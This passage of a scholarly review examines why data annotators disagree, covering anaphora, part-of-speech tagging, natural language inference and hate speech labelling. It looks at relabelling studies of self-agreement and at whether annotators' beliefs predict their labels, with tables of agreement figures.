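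Poesio and Artstein attribute 2.7% of the judgements in the first half of their dialogue to carelessness or obvious mistakes, and all the other disagreement to genuine ambiguity. That seems to attribute too much to ambiguity. In 27 of the 63 ambiguous cases, students disagreed about whether a phrase referred to something already mentioned or introduced something new. For example, a later mention of "oranges" could mean the same oranges or more of them, and the instructions gave students no way to mark both possibilities. Several students also used two links when a phrase referred to two things together, such as the engine and the boxcar. Harvey and colleagues would call at least some of these cases gaps in the instructions.

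### Separating ambiguity from error in a larger dataset

One railway dialogue cannot show how common such ambiguity is. Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues (2019) collected far more data through an online game, Phrase Detectives, for *A Crowdsourced Corpus of Multiple Judgments and Disagreement on Anaphoric Interpretation*. Players see a highlighted phrase and say what it refers to. If they give different answers, the game shows each answer to further players, who agree or disagree with it. The dataset covers 542 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles and fiction, with about 108,000 phrases. Each phrase received 20.6 judgements on average, made up of 12.6 original answers and 8 votes on other players' answers.

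The share of phrases with more than one reading depends greatly on what counts as a reading:

| Condition for counting a phrase | Share of phrases |
|---|---|
| Players gave at least two different answers | 64.3% |
| At least two answers had more support than opposition | 47.3% |
| Two experts judged the phrase genuinely ambiguous (two fairy tales only) | about 9% |
| A statistical model gave at least two answers a probability above 50% | 2.4% to 4.3% |

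The model estimates how reliable each player is and discounts answers accordingly. It seems to discount them too heavily, since it found only about a fifth of the phrases that the experts considered ambiguous. The experts' 9% is probably the best of these estimates, although it comes from two people's reading of 865 phrases. Poesio and colleagues suspect that the true figure is much higher.

Players disagreed about 633 of those 865 phrases. The experts judged 80 genuinely ambiguous and attributed another 91 to the game's interface or the labelling scheme. The remaining 462 were nearly three quarters of the disagreements, and player errors were frequent. This supports part of the contrast Leonardelli and colleagues draw, because most disagreement about anaphora in these stories did not come from the text having two good readings.

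Two annotators labelled all of OntoNotes, a standard dataset for anaphora resolution, and disagreed on about 20% of phrases. Poesio and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes 25% of these disagreements to annotator error, 36.5% to limitations of the labelling scheme and about 7.5% to the interface. The remaining 31%, around 7% of all phrases, were cases of unclear interpretation or disagreement about the referent. The published dataset contains only the adjudicator's choices, so users cannot tell which corrected a mistake and which picked between two defensible readings. Phrase Detectives, by contrast, keeps the competing answers. Yu, Paun and colleagues (2022) expanded it to 805 documents and 383,000 phrases in *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus*.

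Most references seem to have an answer that ordinary readers can find. In *ezCoref*, Gupta, Karpinska and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers a tutorial of about 20 minutes that taught only the kinds of reference that seven existing datasets treat alike. The workers then relabelled 240 short passages from those datasets, and their agreement with the experts exceeded 90%. They had already passed a test that required 90% agreement on a practice passage, so the figure is better evidence about competent readers than about crowdworkers in general.

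Some of the remaining differences came from labelling conventions rather than ambiguity. In one sentence, a journalist imagines the CIA warning plotters, "You have the right to conceal your coup intentions". The crowdworkers treated "you" and "your" as the same person. One expert dataset, ARRAU, labels both words as referring to nobody in particular, while OntoNotes leaves them unmarked. The experts presumably understood the sentence as well as the crowdworkers did.

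### Grammar as a matter of convention

Conventions matter even more in part-of-speech tagging, which Basile placed near the objective end of the scale. Annotators must decide, for example, whether "social" in "social media" is an adjective or part of a compound noun, and whether "his" in "his car" is a pronoun or a determiner like "the". In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), Plank, Hovy and Søgaard asked annotators with linguistics degrees to tag newspaper text, conversations and tweets, and deliberately gave them no rules for such cases.

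The annotators confused mostly the same pairs of categories in all three kinds of text, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.87. Untrained crowdworkers confused many of the same pairs. A shared misconception, unlike random slips, could produce this pattern, so Plank and colleagues collected 440 pairs of conflicting tags and asked three people with doctorates in linguistics whether each tag was plausible in context. Only about 20% of the conflicting tags were errors, which the team estimates is less than 2% of all tags. When nine members of a linguistics faculty chose between rival analyses of ten hard examples, they disagreed on eight.

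Plank and colleagues withheld the rules, so their study does not show that these disagreements would persist under clear instructions. A rule that possessives are determiners would end the dispute about "his", so Leonardelli and colleagues are right that guidelines and adjudication can settle it. But if nine linguists cannot agree on the correct analysis, the rule creates a right answer for the dataset rather than revealing one that careless annotators had missed. A hate speech policy does the same when it states whether age is a protected characteristic.

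### Inference, and the limits of adding annotators or context

In the best-known study of disagreement in natural language inference, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 crowdworkers. The workers assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was to be true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

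Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reasoned that if a sentence pair has one right answer and workers only make random errors, the ratings should form a single bell-shaped cluster around it, which may be wide if the pair is difficult. If workers interpret the pair in two different ways, there should be two clusters. A model that allows several clusters can always fit the existing ratings more closely than a model with one, so they held back ten ratings per pair and checked which model predicted those better.

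Most pairs had a single cluster, but for 20% the model found a second cluster containing more than a fifth of the ratings. Extra clusters generally improved the predictions. In one of the pairs with a second cluster, workers disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force. New annotators tended to split the same way as earlier ones, so collecting more ratings would only measure the split more precisely.

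This test rules out random error well, but a stable second cluster could also appear if a fifth of the workers misunderstood the question in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions brief and told workers to use their "best judgment". They accept that stricter rules about what counts as an inference could reduce the disagreement somewhat, but would make the task less like ordinary reading.

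Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether missing context caused the disagreement. They built new pairs and showed workers either two single words, two full sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. They expected disagreement to fall as workers saw more, but the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue may explain some of this increase, since paragraphs take more effort to read. A second measure, which responds to separate clusters of ratings rather than to their spread, rose between words and sentences but hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs. Added context did not settle these inferences, although it would settle who had won in the sentence about Anna and Maria. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that a longer text gives readers more material to draw different conclusions from.

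*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) later examined how much of this disagreement comes from sentence structure, using 3,113 pairs with 100 labels each. It focused on words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change the inferences a sentence allows. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals do. If readers miss the effect of such words, they should disagree more about sentences that contain them.

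The type of logical word in the second sentence of each pair explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement. A model with 20 such features explained about 5%. Given one pair with above-average disagreement and one without, a similar model would correctly tell which was which about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People can disagree about a pair of sentences even when it contains no logical trick. One pair in the data consists of the sentence "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the claim that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of 100 annotators, 25 said that the claim followed from the first sentence, 26 that it contradicted it, and 49 that it did neither. Those who said it followed may have taken "can be" to suggest that the offices are not always helpful.

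Choi also used categories of explanation that Hong and colleagues introduced in 2025 to examine 498 pairs from VariErr, a dataset that includes annotators' reasons for their labels. Explanations that relied on background knowledge or on what a speaker implied appeared in 51% of the pairs, while those that cited a logical conflict appeared in 21%. Even on this supposedly linguistic task, people often disagree because they bring different assumptions to the text.

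Language could explain more of the disagreement than these small percentages suggest, because Choi used pairs on which the original annotators had already split three to two, and a program that detects logical words from a fixed list. The dispute about "swat" is also linguistic, but this method would miss it. Choi notes that Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted disagreement about offensive, hateful and toxic language more accurately, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 against 0.205, but they used a richer set of features, so the results don't show that inference is less predictable than offence.

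### What a text means and how to judge it

Someone who believes hate speech is subjective can accept all of this and reply that it concerns a different kind of disagreement. Poesio and Artstein themselves distinguish ambiguity in anaphora from "differences in the application of subjective categories". In Khurana and colleagues' terms, the manager's "it" is ambiguous, while "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because everyone understands it.

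The reply has some force, because the two disagreements would end differently. If the manager said, "I meant the engine", the students who had chosen the boxcar would presumably change their answer. Even without the manager, all 18 students could probably accept that "it" might refer to either, as nine of them answered. The pronoun may therefore have one right label, "ambiguous". Someone who considers "I hate boomers" hateful has no similar reason to switch to "could be either". They may admit that others disagree and still think those people are wrong, or at least that their own answer is no worse.

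But this distinction between kinds of disagreement does not separate linguistic tasks from social ones. The linguists who could not agree on how to classify words all understood the sentences but were applying a disputed category, as annotators do with "I hate boomers". Inference can involve both kinds of disagreement. Whether swatting is forceful depends on what "swat" means, but annotators must also decide how likely something has to be before it "follows", much as they decide how hostile a complaint has to be before it counts as hate.

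Annotators of hate speech datasets often disagree about what a text means. Leonardelli and colleagues read tweets whose five annotators had split three to two over whether the tweet was offensive. The annotators often needed more context, sometimes because a pronoun referred to an earlier tweet. One tweet predicts that gangs will terrorise the city and that "maybe they'll shoot the Mayor". Without the earlier messages, it is hard to tell whether the writer is attacking someone or just worried about crime. Other tweets contained rhetorical questions or anger with no clear target. The researchers did not count how often each problem occurred, so we cannot tell from their analysis how much disagreement would remain if every annotator understood every tweet.

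The tasks also differ in the consequences of an adjudicator's decision. If a dataset's guidelines classify "his" as a determiner, linguists who disagree can relabel it and nobody is hurt. If a project's guidelines exclude boomers from the groups that hate speech can target, the project takes a side in a dispute that people outside it care about. This is a good reason to be more careful about overruling annotators of hate speech, but it does not show that their question lacks a right answer, since courts settle questions of fact that matter far more to the people involved.

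These studies cannot establish which kind of task produces more disagreement, because they used different annotators, instructions and agreement measures. However, an experiment on repeated labelling has compared anaphora and offence directly.

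## Do annotators give the same label twice?

Annotators should be more likely to repeat a label that reflects a considered view than one they gave by mistake, so researchers can show them the same items again and see which labels change. Intra-annotator agreement, or self-agreement, is how often one annotator gives an item the same label both times, as opposed to inter-annotator (mutual) agreement between different people.

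NLP researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the field's main archive in September 2022. Of more than 80,000 papers, many of which involve no annotation, 56 reported self-agreement. More than half of those were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. None of the 56 considered that inconsistency might be valid or informative, and most of those that gave a reason for measuring self-agreement treated it as quality control.

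The interval between the two rounds matters because people who remember their first answer may just repeat it. A longer interval makes them less likely to remember, but it also gives them time to change their minds. In most of the 56 papers, annotators saw the repeats in the same session. Two papers varied the interval. One, from 2010, had annotators match the words of a sentence to those of its translation, and found that self-agreement fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to a month. The other, from 2017, found that ratings became less consistent as the interval grew from minutes to days.

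### Hate speech, two weeks later

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, half in German and half in English. The instructions defined hateful speech and gave two examples, but otherwise left annotators to their own judgement. At least two weeks later, they labelled the same texts again, with half now in the other language. Twenty-eight people finished, and the results cover only the 22 who correctly answered all the clear-cut test items hidden among the texts.

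Two annotators agreed on 64.2% of texts on average (Cohen's kappa 0.29), while annotators agreed with their own earlier labels on 74.5% (kappa 0.49). The labels therefore depend partly on who gave them. But even annotators who had passed every attention check changed about a quarter of their labels, which can't be detected in a dataset with only one round of labelling.

Individual annotators' self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Random clicking would produce about 50%, so the person at 20.0% may have confused the two labels in one round or switched to a very different standard. Without that annotator, the average would be about 77%.

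Self-agreement was 76.9% for texts that came back in another language and 72.3% for those that came back in the same one. The researchers had expected the opposite, since earlier work suggests that insults feel weaker in a second language. The result is weak evidence that people were not relying on memory, because anyone who recognised the wording of a text should have been more consistent when the wording stayed the same. Self-agreement was also no lower among people who waited as long as eight weeks than among those who waited two, although there were few data points.

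A majority vote of all 22 annotators was more stable than individual annotators' labels, but it still gave the same result in both rounds on only 88.4% of texts. About 11 of the 96 gold labels would have changed if the team had used the second round instead of the first.

Annotators tended to change their own labels more often on the texts that divided them from each other, with a correlation of 0.62. This suggests that many of them were unsure about the divisive texts, since if they had disagreed only because they held firm, opposing views, they would have labelled those texts as consistently as easy ones. Abercrombie and colleagues found that features such as length, offensive words or names of social groups did not strongly predict either agreement between annotators or individuals' consistency.

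Closer supervision may make annotators more consistent. The one earlier paper to measure self-agreement on abusive language, which introduced the ConvAbuse dataset, reported a kappa of 0.89 for experts who were more closely supervised.

### Comparing social and linguistic tasks

Hate speech labels that change a quarter of the time mean little without a comparison. *Consistency is Key* supplies one, and it is the most direct test so far of whether social tasks are more subjective than linguistic ones. It starts from a matrix that combines the two kinds of agreement:

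| | Low mutual agreement | High mutual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Differing perspectives, high subjectivity | Straightforward, good quality |
| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor quality | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

The top-left cell is the important one for hate speech because annotators who often contradict each other but rarely contradict themselves probably have different and possibly equally valid views. Abercrombie and colleagues expected few items in the bottom-right cell, since inconsistent annotators should agree with each other only by chance. An exception might be when a whole population changes its mind, for example about sexual harassment after the #MeToo movement.

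The researchers chose two social tasks, offensive language detection and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive, negative or objective), and two linguistic ones, natural language inference and anaphora resolution. The offensive language items came from Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets and the anaphora items from Phrase Detectives. For each task, the researchers picked 50 items on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot. They recruited new annotators, all native English speakers in the United States, gave them each dataset's original instructions, and called them back after two weeks for a second round. Thirty people started, and 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

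| Task | Mutual agreement | Self-agreement | Mutual kappa | Self kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Entailment (NLI) | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The mutual kappas are close to zero partly because the researchers deliberately chose contested items. Self-agreement was higher than mutual agreement on every task, but annotators changed about a fifth of their labels even for anaphora. Self-agreement among the 16 annotators ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, a much narrower spread than in the 2023 experiment.

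The researchers had predicted that social tasks would be more subjective and that their labels would therefore be more stable. The results did not confirm this. Self-agreement averaged 71.8% on the two social tasks, offence and sentiment, and 76.6% on the two linguistic tasks, anaphora and entailment. Offence and anaphora had the highest self-agreement and mutual agreement, while sentiment and entailment had the lowest, so the split was not between social and linguistic tasks. In pairwise tests, anaphora had significantly higher mutual agreement than sentiment and entailment, and significantly higher self-agreement than sentiment. Offence did not differ significantly from any other task on either measure.

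Sorting the individual items into the cells of the matrix gives a similar picture:

| Task | Ambiguous or difficult | Subjective | Straightforward | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 30% | 18% | 38% | 14% |
| Sentiment | 46% | 10% | 38% | 6% |
| Entailment | 48% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
| Anaphora | 22% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Overall | 36.5% | 14.5% | 40% | 9% |

Nine of the 50 offence items were in the subjective cell, compared with ten of the 50 entailment items. The two social tasks together had 14 subjective items, and the two linguistic tasks had 15.

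These shares are rough, because each item's self-agreement rests on only 16 repeated judgements. If annotators' true self-agreement on an item is 74%, the measured figure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The measured figures for offence items had a standard deviation of only 15 points, so many items are probably in the wrong cell by chance. Chance may also explain why 9% of items fell in the cell that was supposed to be nearly empty.

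Two postdoctoral researchers in NLP and computational linguistics checked whether the cells' names were accurate by reading the instructions and items and labelling each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The agreement between them (kappa) was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. After they resolved their differences with a third researcher, the final labels were not significantly related to the annotators' agreement with each other or with themselves (p = 0.26).

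Abercrombie and colleagues accept that the experiment failed to validate their matrix. It did not refute the matrix either, because verdicts this unreliable would probably not have matched the cells even if the cells were right. But the low kappas cast doubt on the practice of reading a few contested posts and attributing the disagreement to subjectivity. The two readers were specialists doing exactly that, and on most tasks they could not agree about which items were subjective.

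### What the gap between the two figures measures

The difference between self-agreement and mutual agreement is more informative than the two separate scores in the matrix. A short calculation, which neither paper makes, shows why.

Suppose an annotator calls a post hateful with probability *p*, deciding independently each time. The probability that they give the same label twice is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If a second annotator calls the post hateful with probability *q*, the probability that the two agree is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

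Now average over many annotators. For each label, self-agreement depends on the mean of the squared probabilities, and mutual agreement depends on the square of the mean probability. The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance, so

self-agreement − mutual agreement = sum over labels of the variance, between annotators, in the probability of giving that label

The same holds for an average over many posts, and for a small group of annotators if the variance is the usual sample variance.

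For example, suppose half the annotators would call a post hateful 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Mutual agreement is 50%, but self-agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. The gap of 32 points is the sum of the variances across annotators for "hateful" and "not hateful", which are 0.16 each. If instead every annotator chose each label half the time, mutual agreement and self-agreement would both be 50%, and the gap would be zero. Both posts would look equally contested after one round of labelling, although annotators hold opposing views only on the first.

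The gap therefore measures how much the label depends on who gives it. Dividing it by the total disagreement between annotators gives the share of disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. The rest comes from individual annotators giving the same item different labels on different occasions.

| Task | Number of labels | Gap, in percentage points | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
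| Hate speech (2023) | 2 | 10.3 | 29% |
| Offence (2025) | 2 | 6.1 | 19% |
| Sentiment (2025) | 3 | 5.6 | 15% |
| Entailment (2025) | 3 | 14.0 | 34% |
| Anaphora (2025) | 2 | 4.3 | 18% |

On these figures, about four fifths of the disagreement about offence would remain if every annotator had the same tendencies. Entailment, which researchers usually count as a linguistic task, has the label that depends most on the annotator. This fits Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that new annotators split over an inference in much the same way as earlier ones.

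Even a gap of 6.1 points corresponds, with two labels, to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in how often different annotators would give the same text a particular label. If the average person called a tweet offensive 60% of the time, many individuals would do so as rarely as 43% of the time or as often as 77%. For the hate speech texts from 2023, the standard deviation would be about 23 points.

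### How much weight the comparison can bear

The differences between the tasks may be partly due to chance, and neither paper gives a margin of error for the gap between self-agreement and mutual agreement. For the 2025 data, the spread between items gives a rough margin of about 4 points either way for offence, 3 for anaphora, and 5 for sentiment and entailment, assuming the two kinds of agreement were as strongly correlated as in 2023. These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items, and a different 16 annotators could shift the figures further. The gaps for offence and anaphora are therefore indistinguishable, but the gap for entailment is probably larger than the one for offence.

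Comparing tasks with the same number of labels also seems fairer, because a third label changes how often people agree by chance. The social task has a slightly larger gap than the linguistic one among the two-label tasks, but a much smaller gap among the three-label tasks. Neither pattern supports a general rule about social tasks.

The anaphora task was easier than its name suggests. Annotators had to say only whether a phrase referred to something, as "it" does in "I dropped it" but not in "it is raining", and not what it referred to. Poesio and Artstein's students disagreed about whether the railway manager's "it" meant the engine or the boxcar, but in this task it would have counted as referring either way. The experiment does not test real anaphora resolution, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

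The choice of contested items also limits the conclusion. People are about as likely to repeat their label for a divisive tweet as for a divisive phrase, but this doesn't show how many tweets or phrases are divisive. A task on which 40% of items divide people could reasonably count as more subjective than one on which 5% do, even if people repeat their labels equally often on the divisive items in both.

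The calculation also assumes that the two rounds are alike and independent. If annotators remember their first labels, self-agreement rises and the calculated gap is too large. An angry tweet about a famous murder case may be easier to remember than a pair of sentences about tourist offices, in which case the true gap for offence is even smaller than 6.1. If annotators change their standards between rounds, the calculated gap can be too small, because self-agreement falls without annotators necessarily disagreeing more with each other.

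*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) shows how large that effect can be. Two annotators rated how subjective each of 250 texts was, then did so again later. Their second ratings correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first ratings. A gap calculated from these figures would be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Something must have changed between the rounds, perhaps the annotators' understanding of the scale.

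In the 2023 experiment, half of the repeated texts appeared in a different language the second time, so their two labels are not directly comparable. When only the texts that stayed in the same language are counted, self-agreement falls to 72.3% and the gap shrinks to about 8 points.

By far the largest set of repeated labels suggests that lasting differences between annotators can matter more than this. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used 100,696 repeated judgements from a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted their own earlier label 29.1% of the time. Two different people would disagree about such a comment roughly 49% of the time, so the gap is about 20 points, or 40% of the disagreement between two people.

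This is probably an overestimate. Each comment had only 4 to 10 annotators by default, so some comments that looked evenly split were not. Crowdsourcing projects also tend to repeat items as attention checks, which makes it more likely that annotators remembered their first answer. Gordon and colleagues had no repeated labels for any linguistic task, so their data can't be used to compare tasks, despite its size. But the data does make it hard to argue that disagreement about toxicity is only noise.

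### When changing a label is not a mistake

Annotators can give the same text two different labels without making a mistake either time. This is a problem for relabelling, which depends on their views staying the same between rounds while their mistakes vary.

In the simplest case, an annotator finds a post borderline. They may label it differently a fortnight later without changing their mind, because the form offers only "hateful" and "not hateful", and both describe their opinion equally badly. If most annotators find the post borderline, they will give it different labels even though they hold the same view, because the boundary between the labels is vague.

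Purely personal judgements can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and said which they would rather receive, a question only they could answer. Three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and they were particularly inconsistent where their original preference had been slight. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators labelled sentences by their own reactions, including whether a sentence was annoying. When the sentences reappeared, one annotator kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67.

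Given these results, the matrix would place weak preferences in the "ambiguous or difficult" cell, even though a question about preference is clearly subjective. Low self-agreement on offensive tweets is therefore poor evidence that offence has a right answer which annotators are struggling to find.

Gordon and colleagues deal with instability by trying to recover what they call the primary label, the one an annotator would give most often if they could label the same item many times, attentively and without remembering. If the annotator departs from it with probability *p*, two labels will differ when exactly one of them is a departure:

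self-disagreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the evenly split comments, self-disagreement of 29.1% gives a *p* of about 18%, so on average an annotator's label on a single occasion would match their primary label about 82% of the time. This is higher than the 70.9% self-agreement because a departure from the primary label on either occasion can make the two labels disagree.

Removing the departures is sensible if they are slips, but the paper questions whether all of them are. It points out that a fact-checker who judges the same article differently on a second reading has probably not made a mistake, but may have focused on a different part of it. The same could easily happen with a post that combines a fair complaint about housing with a sneer about migrants. An annotator who notices mainly the complaint the first time and mainly the sneer the second might accept both labels as reasonable.

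Changes in an expert's reading can follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared readings of three Sumerian myths that one expert had made months apart. The expert divided the text in much the same places each time but gave the parts different labels from a set of seven causal functions. The sequence of functions was similar in each reading but started one step earlier or later, which random slips would not produce. However, the study covers only one person and three myths, and interpreting a myth leaves more room for choice than labelling a tweet.

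People may also change a label because they have learnt something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 annotators read dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager, and pick out the techniques used, such as flattery, from a list of 20. The annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and people aged 18 or 19. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again without seeing their earlier answers.

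Annotators' self-agreement averaged 0.442, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha for sets of labels. Agreement between annotators was lower, at 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the second. On average, annotators kept 65% of their technique labels. They kept 74.5% of their labels for flattery but only 40.8% for "liking", which they most often replaced with the more specific "labeling". Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent than the others (0.514 compared with 0.394).

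In interviews, annotators described reinterpreting irony as manipulation and finding hidden intent in remarks that had seemed neutral. One called this a deeper analysis, not a revision. If that is right, some of the second labels were better informed than the first, and perfect self-agreement would have meant that the annotators had learnt nothing. But the researchers interviewed only five people, who could not fully explain some of the changes. The team had also held a session after the first round to clear up technical misunderstandings, so the two rounds differed slightly.

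Markiewicz and colleagues also report that language models identified techniques slightly better when they learnt from the second-round labels. With 30 examples, the overlap between the model's answers and the annotators' majority labels on other dialogues rose from 0.521 to 0.536. This is weak evidence that the annotators had learnt, because the same people labelled those other dialogues after the first round. The second-round labels may match those later labels better simply because the annotators had settled into habits by then.

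This is one of the larger recent relabelling studies by number of annotators (25), but it has fewer repeated judgements than the four-task comparison, which collected 3,200. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes a public release of 749 pairs of first and second annotations from the project, with the annotators' written descriptions of intentions and consequences. Other researchers can use these to examine whether annotators who changed a label also read the dialogue differently the second time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable set for hate speech.

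### Self-consistency as a quality check

Self-agreement is useful for judging the quality of a dataset, even if a changed label is not always an error. Unlike agreement between annotators, it does not drop when someone consistently holds a minority view. A team that expects legitimate disagreement can therefore use it to look for careless work without pressing everybody towards the same answer.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, checked annotators' consistency within a single session. Annotators first said whether a tweet contained language that demeaned people or incited violence, and whether it targeted a demographic group. The project defined a tweet as hateful if it did both. Annotators then judged directly whether the tweet was hateful. This judgement matched their earlier answers 94.5% of the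 time, although agreement between annotators was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 and raw agreement of 72%.

The 94.5% shows that the annotators mostly applied the definition coherently, but not that they would find the same tweets demeaning a month later. They were checking one judgement against another they had made moments before, so the figure is not comparable with the 74.5% from 2023.

Rahman and colleagues discarded the 274 tweets that failed the check. In about half of these cases, the annotator had called the tweet hateful without identifying both a target group and demeaning or violent language. Some of these annotators made plain errors, such as marking pornography as hateful. Others may have understood hate speech more broadly than the definition allowed, and a consistency check removes their disagreement with the definition along with the errors.

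Relabelling costs money, so some researchers estimate consistency without it. *ARTICLE* (2024) uses language models to identify unreliable annotators in two datasets of offensive speech. Such a method can compare an annotator's labels on different posts, but it cannot detect whether the annotator would change their mind about the same post. For VariErr, a dataset of inferences, annotators later judged whether their own explanations made sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that because they did so only once, a statistical model of those judgements cannot separate temporary inconsistency from other unexplained variation.

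Requiring a minimum self-agreement score would be risky because it would exclude people who are honestly undecided, and perhaps people who improve with practice. It would also pass some annotators who do bad work, since someone who labels every post "not hateful" without reading it has perfect self-agreement, as does someone who labels every post containing a swear word as hateful. Both would widen the gap between self-agreement and mutual agreement and make the task look more subjective than it is.

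Relabelling does not show whether lasting differences between annotators come from such habits or from their values. If values are the cause, people who share a background or beliefs should tend to give similar labels.

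## Do annotators' backgrounds and beliefs predict their labels?

Annotators make accidental errors whatever their politics, so if those errors were the only source of disagreement, two large groups with different beliefs would label the same posts hateful about equally often. If annotators' values shape their labels, the groups should differ in a direction that fits those values.

Some groups may label more carelessly than others, which complicates comparisons between them. Suppose 10% of attentive readers would call a certain post hateful. If 30% of a group clicks at random, the group's rate will be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. For a post that 90% of attentive readers would call hateful, its rate will be 78%. The group would look stricter than an attentive group about harmless posts and more lenient about hateful ones, even if both groups had the same values.

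Few datasets can be used to test whether annotators' backgrounds and beliefs predict their labels. Of the 135 that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 include no demographic information about annotators, and only three include their political leanings.

### Religious belief and misogyny

Almanea and Poesio built *ArMIS* to study how beliefs affect labels. Three annotators judged from their own perspective whether each of 964 Arabic tweets was misogynistic. They were a woman who described her Islamic beliefs as liberal, a woman who described hers as moderate, and a man who called himself conservative.

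Fleiss' kappa for all three annotators was 0.525. It was 0.572 for the liberal and the moderate, 0.552 for the moderate and the conservative, and 0.444 for the liberal and the conservative. The two people whose beliefs were furthest apart agreed least, as the hypothesis predicts, but with only three pairs this would happen by chance one time in three.

Almanea and Poesio also found that the liberal annotator chose "misogyny" for 311 tweets, the moderate for 448 and the conservative for 424. The liberal differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.000001), but the moderate and the conservative did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.27). Since those two were of different sexes but had fairly similar beliefs, Almanea and Poesio suggest that beliefs matter more than gender.

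The differences are too large and one-sided to result from equal carelessness. The totals and kappas imply that the liberal and moderate women disagreed about roughly 197 tweets, and that the moderate woman labeled about 167 of them misogynistic. If both had applied the same standard and made mistakes at the same rate, the split would have been close to even.

However, the tiny p-values are evidence only that these particular people would probably differ on more tweets of the same kind, not that other liberals and conservatives would. Given enough tweets, any two people with slightly different thresholds will differ by a statistically significant amount, even if they share a religion, sex and home. The liberal annotator may have stood out because of her beliefs, or because of her age, dialect or reading of the instructions.

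In a follow-up with more people and fewer tweets, 16 women and 16 men labelled 11 especially controversial tweets from the dataset. The table compares how often people with each belief chose "misogyny" in the two studies.

| Self-described belief | Original 964 tweets | Follow-up, 11 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 32% (1 woman) | 80% (3 women, 2 men) |
| Moderate | 46% (1 woman) | 72% (13 women, 11 men) |
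| Conservative | 44% (1 man) | 39% (3 men) |

Belief was again significant (p = 0.0001), but the order had reversed. Liberals found the most misogyny in the follow-up, whereas the one liberal annotator in the original data had found the least. The choice of tweets may explain this, or the original liberal annotator may have been unusual. In either case, knowing that an annotator was liberal would not have helped predict whether they would use the "misogyny" label more or less often.

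The p-value is also too low, because the test treats 352 labels as independent when they came from 32 people. Liberal and moderate men chose "misogyny" equally often (73%), so the effect among men comes entirely from the three conservative men. Beliefs made no significant difference among women, but no conservative women took part. Gender made no significant difference among liberals or moderates.

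### Racist beliefs and racist posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, recruited far more people and measured their beliefs with questionnaires. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without using slurs, five were everyday remarks in African American English, and five contained swearwords.

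Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings. The correlation was −0.51 for offensiveness and −0.57 for racism, so these beliefs account for 26% and 33% of the variation in ratings between participants. Those who thought hate speech does more harm gave higher ratings (0.45 and 0.53), and more conservative participants gave lower ones (−0.37 and −0.44).

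Race mattered much less. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for white participants, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Their ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Women and men differed by a similar amount in their offensiveness ratings, 0.32 standard deviations.

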